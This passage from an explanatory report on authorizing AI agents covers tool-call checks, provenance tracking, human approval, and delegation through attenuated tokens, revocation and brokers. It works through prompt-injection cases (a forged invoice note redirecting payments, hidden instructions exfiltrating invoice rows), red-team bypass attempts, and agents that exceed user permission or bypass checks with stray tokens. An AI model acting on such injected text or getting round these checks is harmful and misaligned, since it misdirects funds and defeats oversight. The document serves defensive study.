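If the model could add accounts to the approved list, the forged note could lead it to change both the list and the tool call, and the check would pass. ScopeGate therefore takes its rules from settings that the company's staff write, and it applies them without using a language model.

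Mellafe Zuvic extends this to indirect influence. No rule may come from a model's output at any stage, including when someone first draws up the list. Suppose a different agent updates the supplier records from incoming mail. The forger's account could enter those records, and ScopeGate would later find it on the approved list.

### ScopeGate's tests

Mellafe Zuvic tried 48 fixed ways of getting a forbidden call past ScopeGate's check, such as invisible characters in an account number, altered tool names and odd amounts. None worked. In another test, a model played the attacker for 40 rounds and received ScopeGate's reason after each refusal. All 29 of its unauthorized attempts failed. In the other rounds, it made nine malformed calls and two harmless calls that ScopeGate allowed. ScopeGate also allowed all ten calls in a separate set of harmless ones.

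The fixed tests exposed a flaw in an earlier version, which rejected a value only if it was greater than the ceiling. NaN ("not a number"), a special value computers use for undefined results, is never greater than anything, so it passed the check. The current version accepts only finite numbers within the range.

These tests are small, and Mellafe Zuvic built the check, the attacks and the mock payment system. Ten harmless calls are weak evidence of how ScopeGate would perform in everyday use. If it wrongly refused a quarter of harmless calls, a random sample of ten would still show no refusals about 6% of the time. The attack results are more convincing because they depend on a simple check of whether an account is on the list, but they don't show that a company's own list would be correct.

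### Enforcing all three limits

The safe target for an agent's permissions is U ∩ A ∩ T, the set of actions that the user may take, the organisation permits the agent to take, and the task requires. A check on each call can enforce this limit if the system can determine what each of the three sets contains.

| Set | Source the check can use | Answer for a $4,200 draft to Northgate's real account |
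|---|---|---|
| U | The company's access system, searched under the name in the signed token | Dana may draft payments, but the receptionist may not |
| A | The policy that administrators wrote for the agent | The tool, account and amount are all permitted |
| T | Dana's request | Permitted if she asked for this payment |

ScopeGate's published procedure doesn't look up the user, so on its own it enforces only A. Enforcing U as well takes only ordinary engineering, provided the token identifies both Dana and her agent.

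T is the hardest because Dana states it in ordinary language, and a fixed policy can't replace her request. *ScopeJudge* (2026) tested model-based checks on agents that probe computer systems for weaknesses. When the checks were given a general policy but not the user's request, the median check caught 0.5% of the calls that went beyond the task.

One approach is to translate the request into rules before the agent starts. In *MasDrift* (2026), a model compares each call's values with a rule derived from the task and returns "match", "mismatch" or "uncertain". If Dana asked for "this week's invoices", a call to read invoice 4471 might well be uncertain, because the number doesn't show when the invoice arrived.

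Anthropic instead uses a model to check its coding agent's tool calls against the user's messages. This model doesn't receive the agent's explanations, which might bias its decisions, or tool results, which might contain hostile instructions. In tests it blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary calls, but it missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had exceeded what the user had allowed. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the model identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said as consent. For example, one user's request to "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) didn't clearly permit the agent to overwrite the code's shared history.

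Better models may reduce such errors, but Siu and colleagues caution that a perfect test of whether an action serves the user's objective may not exist. A company can limit the consequences by using the estimate of T only to remove permissions. The agent then can't go beyond U ∩ A, even if the estimate is completely wrong.

### Tracking where each value came from

An approved list works for supplier accounts, which rarely change, but less well for values nobody could list in advance, such as a new customer's address. For these, a check can instead use where the value came from. *PROVISO* (Yan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a payment in which the agent can take the amount from the invoice, but only the user can decide who gets the money.

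The best-known design of this kind is CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind introduced in 2025. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, describe how it divides the work. For Dana's payments, it would go like this:

1. A planning model sees Dana's request but none of the invoices. It writes a short program that reads each invoice, extracts the amount and drafts a payment.
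2. A second model, which has no tools, reads the invoices and extracts the values the program needs.
3. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program. It labels every value with its sources and with who may read it, and passes the labels on to anything calculated from that value.
4. Before each tool call, the interpreter applies the company's rules to the labels. A rule could refuse any payment whose account number came from an invoice.

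If the forged note contained an instruction to email the supplier list to a stranger, the agent would not do so, because the program contains no such step. A false account number in the note could still reach a step that is in the program, so CaMeL also needs the labels.

CaMeL applies its rules to one call at a time, while the program runs. Nikolaou and colleagues built CaMeLoT to check the whole program before it runs. If a plan would reach a risky step without the required approval, CaMeLoT can reject it and request a better one from the planning model. Other successors to CaMeL extend its tracking across separate tasks or between agents, according to *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026).

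The main drawback is that agents leave some tasks unfinished. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) measured this on 112 industrial-maintenance tasks in which one agent directs several others. It compared agents without CaMeL, agents that each ran CaMeL, and agents that ran multi-CaMeL, a new version that also keeps untrusted values out of the instructions one agent gives another.

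| Model | Tasks completed without CaMeL | With CaMeL | With multi-CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 88.4% | 67.0% | 67.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 87.5% | 82.1% | 79.5% |
| GPT-4.1 | 81.2% | 64.3% | 48.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 75.9% | 55.4% | 50.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 64.3% | 20.5% | 26.8% |

Each figure has a margin of error of about six to nine percentage points, so GPT-5.5's loss with CaMeL could be due to chance, but the other losses are too large for that. Most failures happened because the planning model had to commit to a program before seeing any data. If one of Dana's invoices had a credit note attached, an ordinary agent could look it up, but a CaMeL agent could do so only if its program already allowed for credit notes.

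Peters-Gill and colleagues ran all of these tests without any security rules on the labels. The table therefore shows only the penalty from fixing the plan in advance, and refused calls could increase it.

On a separate set of attacks, the average success rate fell from 12.9% without CaMeL to 0.2% with it and to zero with multi-CaMeL. GPT-5.5 resisted every attack even without CaMeL, so CaMeL gave it no measurable protection to offset its unfinished tasks, though harder attacks might have given a different result. *APPA* (2026) tested another system that tracks information. With its controls open, 30.0% to 39.5% of attacks succeeded and agents completed 90.0% to 92.5% of their tasks. With the controls on, none of 720 attacks succeeded, but agents completed only 64.2% to 76.7% of their tasks.

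*The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) finds that the loss from enforcement grows with the number of tool calls a task needs, and that giving the sensitive tools to separate agents reduces it.

### Asking a person to approve

When no rule can decide, the agent can stop and ask Dana. She knows what she meant by her request, so she should be the best judge of T, but in practice people approve too much.

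Anthropic paid 1,053 testers to take part in a coding study and replaced one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. Anthropic's automatic check blocked 89% of the same commands. The company published these results to explain why it was making that check the default. The testers also weren't working on their own code, so they had less to lose than a real user. But the decline over a session fits the findings of *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), an interview and survey study in which practitioners described becoming less careful over time and clicking through familiar requests.

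Some people stop reviewing actions altogether. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of agents damaging files, and in 80 of them the user had switched on automatic approval. In 31, the approval request didn't show what the command would do. For example, approving a routine-looking request to run `python3 setup.py` permits whatever the script contains.

Checks work better when the agent's request includes more information about the action. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send an auditor only the totals. A hidden instruction leads the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a file, and the agent then asks to send that file to the auditor. The tool and the recipient are both approved, but the request doesn't show what the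 file contains.

In one study, 80 volunteers each judged 12 requests to approve an action, half of them unsafe. With an ordinary request, they approved 55.0% of the unsafe actions. When the request also showed the exact values, the user's original instructions and a log of earlier steps, they approved 32.5%. A version that connected the steps in one statement, such as that the attachment was built from raw invoice rows, reduced this to 24.2%, though this further drop could be due to chance. Approval of harmless requests fell from 91.7% with the ordinary request to 85.8% with the version that connected the steps.

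Reviewers took a median of 33 seconds per decision with the best version. At that rate, reviewing 200 agent actions a day would take nearly two hours, and the reviewer would still approve many of the unsafe ones. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) therefore suggests setting rules based on risk, so that low-risk actions go ahead, risky ones need approval, and the system always blocks some others.

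Another option is to ask the user to approve the whole plan. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) describes systems that do this instead of asking at each step. Anthropic's users reject 39% of the plans its agent proposes but only 3% of its individual requests, which suggests that they read plans more carefully. However, a plan may not contain the values that matter. Dana could approve "draft a payment for each invoice" before anyone had seen the forged account number.

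### What the check can miss

A permitted action can serve the wrong purpose. Suppose Dana is disputing Northgate's invoice and tells the agent to leave it unpaid. If a reminder arrives and the agent drafts the payment anyway, with the right account and amount, ScopeGate would allow it. Participants in *Let the Agent Do It?* described the same kind of problem, with agents doing more than they were asked while staying within their permissions.

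Small permitted actions can also add up to a forbidden one. *Compositional Policy Violations* (Kurady, Grandhi et al., 2026) describes an agent that buys office supplies and may spend up to $100 at a time without approval and $250 a day in total. It makes three $90 purchases in a day, each within the $100 limit, but the total of $270 exceeds the daily limit. A check that receives only the current call can't block the third purchase without also blocking the first, because its input is the same both times. Making the check more accurate wouldn't help, because the call doesn't include the day's earlier spending.

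A check can catch problems that span several actions if it keeps a running record of those actions outside the agent. In a test in *Agent Control Protocol* (2026), one agent made 500 transfer requests, each valid by itself. A check without such a record approved all of them, and one with a record approved two. A company with 500 genuine transfers to make would have to write its rules to allow them.

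*Bounded Agents* (2026) uses such a record to refuse any call that would complete a forbidden combination, for example reading a confidential file and then sending an email outside the company. It includes a proof that no forbidden result can occur if the written rules cover at least one necessary combination for each such result, but someone still has to identify those combinations. The record also covers only one session, so an agent that kept what it had read could send the email in the next one. Surapani and colleagues list limits on combined actions among the main unsolved problems in authorizing agents.

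A check also enforces rules that are wrong. Anthropic found that many users of its coding agent had created rules allowing any Python command to run without asking for permission. They may only have wanted to run their own scripts, but a Python program can delete files or send data anywhere, so such a rule permits almost everything. The agent's automatic mode now ignores these rules.

Finally, the check has no effect on a call that doesn't pass through it. An agent that finds a stray token, as the PocketOS agent did, can send its request directly, bypassing ScopeGate. According to Surapani and colleagues, a check close to the model has more information about the task but is easier to bypass, while one close to the accounting system is harder to avoid but may have information only about whose credential arrived. They recommend checks in several places. Keeping the credential in the checking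 program, where the agent can't read it, also helps.

### Do strict rules make agents useless?

People use agents because they can deal with the unexpected, and a rule written in advance may forbid the step that an unexpected problem requires. The CaMeL results support this objection, since Claude Fable 5's task completion rate fell by more than 21 percentage points. Many companies would reject a tool that failed that much more often.

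Other checks interfere much less with harmless tasks. Hossain and colleagues also tested a program that tracks what each file was made from and blocks calls that break the user's instructions. With one small model, it reduced harmful actions from 52 to 6 in 120 attacked runs, while completed harmless tasks fell from 104 to 100 out of 120. With another, harmful actions fell from 58 to 7 and completed tasks from 110 to 106. The program needed a full record of the agent's actions. When part of the record was missing and the program blocked every uncertain call, agents completed only 76.7% of the harmless tasks.

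Tracking where information came from can prevent needless refusals. *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (2026) reports that, in tests with personal records, agents completed 72.4% of harmless tasks under a defence that tracked sources, compared with 25.1% under one that checked only the agent's output.

A check can also help an agent finish its work. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) describes fixed rules that compare each call with the current state of a database. When a rule refuses a call, it returns a reason so that the agent can try something else. Task success rose, mostly because of one precise rule about which cancellations were allowed. But the design gives up some safety because a call goes ahead if a rule crashes, whereas ScopeGate would refuse it.

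The loss therefore depends on what the rule restricts. Refusing payments to unlisted accounts interferes with the agent's work only when the company has a new supplier or an existing one changes banks, and a careful clerk would check in those cases too. Making the agent fix its whole plan before it opens an invoice interferes whenever an invoice contains something the plan didn't anticipate. Dana's employer could apply the account list to every payment and require fixed plans only for work in which an agent reads strangers' messages and can also move money.

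## Passing authority from one agent to another

An agent often gives part of its work to another agent, and the limits on the original request may not carry over. Suppose Dana's employer divides the invoice work between a main agent, which takes requests from staff, and a finance agent, which handles payments through a service account that can change them.

| Step | What happens | Limit on the job |
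|---|---|---|
| 1 | Dana asks the main agent to summarise ten invoices, and the company gives it a token that can only read those ten | Read only |
| 2 | The main agent reads a message attached to Northgate Paper's invoice, which asks the company to send payment 88 to a new bank account | Read only |
| 3 | The main agent tells the finance agent to process the invoice and redirect payment 88 | None: **the limit was lost here** |
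| 4 | The finance agent asks the accounting system for the change, using its own service account | Whatever the account may do |
| 5 | The accounting system finds that the credential is valid and covers the action, so it changes the payment | Whatever the account may do |

The false instruction arrived at step 2 but could do no damage there because the main agent's token was read-only. At step 3, the main agent passed on the job without that token or any mention that Dana wanted only a summary. The accounting system then correctly found that the finance agent's account may change payments. On the authority map that Surapani and colleagues describe, no line leads from Dana to a permission to change payment 88.

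The finance agent could have asked for proof that someone had authorized the change. A report for the Australian government, *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), notes that developers generally don't train models to question the authority of whoever prompts them. It advises against treating a request from another agent as proof of authorization.

The limit can also disappear without a hostile message. *MasDrift* points out that a delegated goal is separate from its authorization boundary, so an agent can pass on the goal without the boundary. If the main agent had only told the finance agent to deal with Northgate's invoice, the finance agent might have paid it.

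### Attenuation

Attenuation means passing on authority in a form that the recipient can narrow but not widen. Let C₀ be the permissions that Dana's request gives the main agent, C₁ those that the main agent passes to the finance agent, and so on. The rule for every handoff is:

Cᵢ₊₁ ⊆ Cᵢ

Each grant lies inside the one before it, so every later grant in the chain lies inside C₀. Dana's request covers reading ten invoices. Changing payment 88 isn't in C₀, so it can't be in any later grant, whatever the main agent writes in its message and even if nobody notices that Northgate's message is suspicious. Similarly, if the main agent passes on access to only one invoice, no later agent in the chain can regain access to the other nine.

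The rule protects payment 88 only if the finance agent must use the grant it received. If the agent can use its service account instead, as it did at step 4, narrowing Dana's grant does not protect the payment.

Only the authorization server can narrow the scope of an ordinary OAuth token, according to *AIP* (2026), a proposal for an agent identity protocol. To pass on only part of its authority, an agent must therefore request a new token from the server.

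### How macaroons work

*Macaroons* (Birgisson, Politz and colleagues, 2014) introduced a token that its holder can restrict further without contacting anyone. A macaroon contains an identifier, a list of restrictions called caveats, and a signature that depends on both.

The signature comes from HMAC, a hash function that takes a key as well as a message. Nobody can feasibly compute the result without the key, or work out the key from the result. Suppose the accounting system has a secret key, K, and creates a macaroon for Dana's task:

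s₀ = HMAC(K, "token 7051")

s₁ = HMAC(s₀, "operation = read")

s₂ = HMAC(s₁, "invoice = 4471")

1. The accounting system computes s₀ and gives it to the company's login program with the identifier "token 7051".
2. The login program adds the read-only restriction. It uses s₀ as the key to compute s₁, and gives the main agent the identifier, the restriction and s₁, but not s₀.
3. The main agent wants help with a single invoice. It adds the invoice number, computes s₂ with s₁ as the key, and gives the finance agent the identifier, both restrictions and s₂.
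4. The finance agent sends all of this with its request. The accounting system has K, so it can recompute the whole chain and compare the result with s₂. If they match, it checks that the request satisfies every restriction.

If the finance agent deletes "invoice = 4471" from the list, the accounting system will require the signature s₁. The agent has only s₂ and can't compute s₁ from it. It can add a restriction, such as a time limit, because that requires only s₂. Adding "operation = read or write" wouldn't let it write, because the request must satisfy every restriction and the earlier one permits only reading.

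An agent can't remove restrictions from a macaroon, but it doesn't have to add any before passing it on. The main agent could pass on s₁ unchanged, and the finance agent could then read all ten invoices. The login program, rather than the main agent, should therefore add the read-only restriction, so that it is already part of the token the main agent passes on.

A restriction can also require fresh proof from another service, for example that Dana is still logged in. The accounting system doesn't need a direct connection to that service.

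A macaroon is still a bearer token, so anyone who steals a copy can use it within its restrictions. Only the service with the secret key can verify a macaroon, which is inconvenient when several companies are involved. *Vouchsafe* (2026) describes Biscuit tokens, a later design whose public-key signatures let other parties verify a token offline. Birgisson and colleagues acknowledge that older public-key systems could already express restrictions like those in macaroons, and that the main advantages of macaroons are speed and ease of adoption.

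### Binding, expiry and revocation

Binding a token to one program's cryptographic key makes a stolen copy useless unless the thief can also impersonate that program. But the issuer must then know in advance which program will do the work. Gallo notes that the next program in a chain may not exist yet when an agent hands over a job. For example, the job may wait in a queue until the company starts a program to process it.

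Expiry limits how long a mistake or theft can do harm, but a fixed time rarely matches the length of a job. *Lingering Authority* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) tested a system that withdraws a coding agent's temporary permission as soon as the subtask that justified it ends. The system rejected all ten attempts to use a permission after it had been withdrawn. A comparison system granted the same permissions at the same moments but never withdrew them, and it allowed all ten attempts. The two systems completed the tasks equally well. Ten attempts are few, but the result follows directly from what the systems do. Withdrawing permissions this way depends on someone having defined when each subtask ends.

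Revocation is harder when agents share a helper. Suppose Priya's agent also gives work to the finance agent, and the company then withdraws the permission that Dana's agent had passed on. A system that shuts off everything below that handoff would also stop the finance agent's work for Priya. Liu, Yu and Jiang (2026), in *VERA*, define the correct target as the agents that no longer have any valid route back to a person or organisation with authority. If G is the network of delegations, e is the one withdrawn, and reach(G) is the set of agents with a valid route, the target is:

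reach(G) \ reach(G without e)

The finance agent isn't in this set because its route through Priya is still valid. In 500 runs of workflows built with LangGraph, Liu and colleagues found 320 cases in which shutting off the whole branch would have stopped a shared agent that still had another valid route. The runs came from 25 combinations of workflow and input, so they don't show how common such sharing is in companies.

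The formula also has to evaluate simultaneous withdrawals together. If the company withdraws Dana's and Priya's delegations at the same moment, a system that checks each withdrawal separately treats the other route as still valid, and leaves the finance agent running with no valid route.

Keeping the finance agent active for Priya also creates a risk that it will finish Dana's cancelled job with Priya's authority. *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) therefore requires an explicit new authorization for any work that continues, and this authorization must be sufficient without the withdrawn one.

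### Agents that outlive their parents

An orphaned agent keeps running after the agent that started it has stopped. If Dana cancels her request after the main agent has handed work to the finance agent, the company may receive several signs that the job is over, but none of them proves that the finance agent's authority has ended.

| What the company observes | What could still happen |
|---|---|
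| The finance agent's host confirms the cancellation | A payment already in a queue goes through |
| The main agent's program exits | The finance agent continues |
| The login system revokes the main agent's token | Another system acts on a request it has already accepted, or accepts a separate token derived from the first |

Zhu and Wang explain that cancellation is cooperative in the Model Context Protocol and in A2A, a protocol for communication between agents. A confirmation means that the other side accepted or attempted the cancellation, but an action may already be under way. Their solution withdraws the authority at its source and places a barrier at every system that can carry out an action, to block anything that depends on the old authority.

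In their simulated tests, a previously scheduled action still went through in two runs that only cancelled the task and in one that only withdrew the authority at its source. The action did not go through in either of the two runs that combined withdrawal with a barrier. If any system can't supply evidence that it has stopped, their procedure reports the result as "indeterminate", however long the company waits.

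Reid and colleagues also recommend simpler precautions. An agent that shuts down should send a shutdown signal to every agent it started, and each agent should have a maximum lifespan in case the signal never arrives. The company can also cap the number of agents running at once. These measures limit how much an orphaned agent can do, but an agent with a one-hour lifespan can still change a payment in its first minute.

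### Four frameworks and a broker

In *Delegation Without Trust* (August 2026), Dantuluri and Sundi assume that an attacker completely controls what an agent's model writes, and examine whether the agent can exceed its delegated authority. They consider four threats: confused deputies, token theft, a compromised sub-agent with broader permissions than its part of the job requires, and privilege escalation, in which hostile text leads an agent to obtain or use permissions beyond its task.

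They audited three frameworks for building agents, along with the Model Context Protocol's authorization rules.

| Framework | How they examined it | Threats its defaults prevent |
|---|---|---|
| LangGraph | Ran it with a scripted agent | None |
| CrewAI | Inspected the code | None |
| AutoGen | Inspected the code | None |
| Model Context Protocol | Read the July 2026 rules | Token theft, in part |

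The protocol gets partial credit because a token for one server doesn't work at another, but its rules don't require agents to narrow authority at each handoff. The three frameworks aren't presented as authorization systems, so the audit shows what developers have to add rather than defects in the frameworks. Many developers may not add it. Dantuluri and Sundi cite a survey by Zhou and colleagues of 7,973 tool servers on the internet. More than 40% of them let callers use tools without any authentication, so narrowing a token wouldn't protect those servers.

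The proposed solution is a broker, a program that sits between the agents and their tools. When one agent hands work to another, the broker issues a new token that covers only the subtask, works only for the receiving agent, and expires quickly. The broker also checks every tool call against the token and records the chain of agents that led to the call. Revoking a token also revokes every token derived from it. An agent can't narrow a token itself, as the holder of a macaroon can, and has to ask the broker for a narrower one.

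The broker blocked all four threats and eleven other attacks on its design, and it accepted none of 200,000 forged tokens. Random forgeries are a weak test because the chance of guessing a valid signature is negligible. Each check took about 2.6 microseconds, so speed is not a reason to avoid them.

In a simulation of 2,000 random delegations in an environment with 8,100 possible actions, a compromised sub-agent could reach all 8,100 with one shared token, but only 1.5 on average with the broker's narrowed tokens.

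Both numbers follow largely from how Dantuluri and Sundi built the scenario. They gave the shared token permission for everything, so the sub-agent could do everything. The narrowed token covered exactly the subtask, so 1.5 is the average size of the subtasks they generated. If they had made the environment ten times bigger, the apparent benefit would have grown tenfold with no change to the broker. They acknowledge that the size of the reduction isn't the main point and emphasise that a narrowed token's reach doesn't grow with the environment, which is true by design. The simulation doesn't show how accurately a company could specify real subtasks, or how often agents would fail because their tokens were too narrow.

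Both authors work for VotalAI, which sells a product based on the same principles. They haven't released the broker or tested it with a live model, and they plan to connect it to the audited frameworks.

### What narrowing can and cannot contain

*DelegateGuard* (October 2026) presents a similar program with more detailed grants. Each specifies who holds it, its purpose, the kinds of data it covers, the permitted operations and recipients, and how many more times the holder may delegate. A new grant can't exceed its parent in any of these respects. Before each action, the program checks the grant and confirms that nobody has revoked any grant above it.

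The guarantee follows by going through the chain one grant at a time. A program outside the model creates the original grant from the user's request. Every later grant must fit inside an active parent, and every action must fit inside an active grant. Any action that runs therefore traces back to something the user authorized. This prevents four kinds of harm:

- sending data to a recipient outside the grant
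- giving another agent more authority than the sender has
- acting after someone has revoked the job
- using a permitted tool with the wrong kind of data

A plain list of permitted recipients would stop only some of these attempts. In tests, it allowed all five attempts to act after revocation and all five attempts to send the wrong data to a permitted recipient, while DelegateGuard blocked all ten.

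The guarantee assumes that every action passes through the program, that the data labels are correct and that the original grant is sensible. In a test that added one unnecessary outside recipient to the original grant, 30 of 45 attacks succeeded because DelegateGuard enforced the grant as written.

None of this keeps a competitor's prices out of a message that the finance agent may send to Northgate. The proof that no monitor blind to content and quantity can prevent such a leak has five steps:

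1. Choose a recipient that the grant permits and that an outsider can read. Here it is Northgate's mailbox.
2. Take a harmless message that the program allows, such as a question about a delivery date.
3. Replace the text with the competitor's prices. Keep the sender, purpose, declared data labels, operation and recipient the same.
4. The program doesn't take the content or the amount of data into account, so its input hasn't changed. It must make the same decision and allow the message.
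5. Northgate reads the prices.

The proof doesn't cover monitors that read the message. In a test with 26 attacks, DelegateGuard let three through, all in a code-review task where the agent had to post comments that outsiders could see. A monitor that looked for the secret text stopped every leak, but it also blocked four of five legitimate actions, because people sometimes need the agent to send confidential data to an authorized recipient. The paper recommends both kinds of check, with content checks for recipients that outsiders can observe.

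### Proof of continuity

The finance agent still has its own service account after Dana's grant is narrowed. The company can't always remove that account, since the agent may need it for Priya's requests or its own nightly work. The accounting system then has to distinguish a change to payment 88 that Priya requested from one that resulted from Dana's summary.

A check that considers only the agent's token and the action can't distinguish the two cases. Gallo therefore proposes proof of continuity, which makes the request behind an action part of every decision. Each step must come with evidence that it continues the previous step, which Gallo calls a proof of relationship, and no step may have more authority than the one before it. Dana's request starts a chain with permission to read ten invoices. The finance agent's power to change payments comes from a different origin, so the agent can't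 use it in her chain. The same action is valid in a chain that Priya starts with permission to change payment 88.

Holding a token proves that a program has a permission, and binding the token to a program proves that the right one is using it. Continuity also proves that the program is using the permission for the request that granted it. A macaroon can provide part of this proof if one of its restrictions limits it to a particular request.

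The proposal is a mathematical model, and Gallo leaves open how to produce the evidence in a real system. The model covers only a single line of steps, whereas agents often divide work and combine the results. It also doesn't specify whether revocation should stop a job already in progress. The hardest problem may be deciding where a chain begins. If the finance agent treats Northgate's new bank account as routine maintenance of supplier records, it could start a new chain under its own authority, and the change would be valid there. Software outside the model would have to determine that the change came from Dana's request.

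### Chains that cross organisations

An administrator can require every agent within one company to use the same broker, but can't require this of agents outside the company. Suppose Dana's employer lets Northgate's agent arrange a delivery at the employer's expense, and Northgate's agent passes the booking to a courier's agent. The employer can control its own systems, but it can't stop the courier's agent or make the courier check the original limit.

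The courier may not even be able to verify the employer's token. *AIP* notes that OAuth can't check tokens across organisations unless they have already agreed to trust each other's login systems. If the employer withdraws its permission, a revocation system that covers only the employer's agents will miss the courier's agents. Liu and colleagues propose signed records that would let the courier work out for itself which agents had lost their authority, but they rely on other systems to deliver the revocation notice.

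Reid and colleagues describe a hypothetical buyer who authorises an agent to spend up to $20,000 on server hardware. During several days of negotiation, the buyer realises the limit should have been $10,000 and corrects it in the company's access system. The agent checked its limit only at the start, so it agrees to a price above the new limit. The seller is another company, and the buyer's practical remedy is the marketplace's dispute process. Checking the limit again just before the purchase would have prevented the overspend, and a cooling-off period would have given the buyer time to cancel.

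Organisations that share a marketplace can agree on such rules in advance. They can also agree to sign their own parts of a common log, so that an investigator can follow a job from one company to the next. A signature shows that a company vouches for its record, but not that the record is true.

On the open internet, there may be no such agreement and nobody who can impose one. Reid and colleagues report that there is no reliable way to announce that a credential is no longer valid without a central provider in contact with everyone who might check it. Current decentralised systems rely on short expiry times instead, which work poorly for long-running agents. If a credential lasts ten minutes, an agent that works for a week has to renew it about a thousand times, and a failed renewal could interrupt the job. If it lasts a week, the courier's agent could keep spending the employer's money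 for up to a week after the employer withdrew permission.
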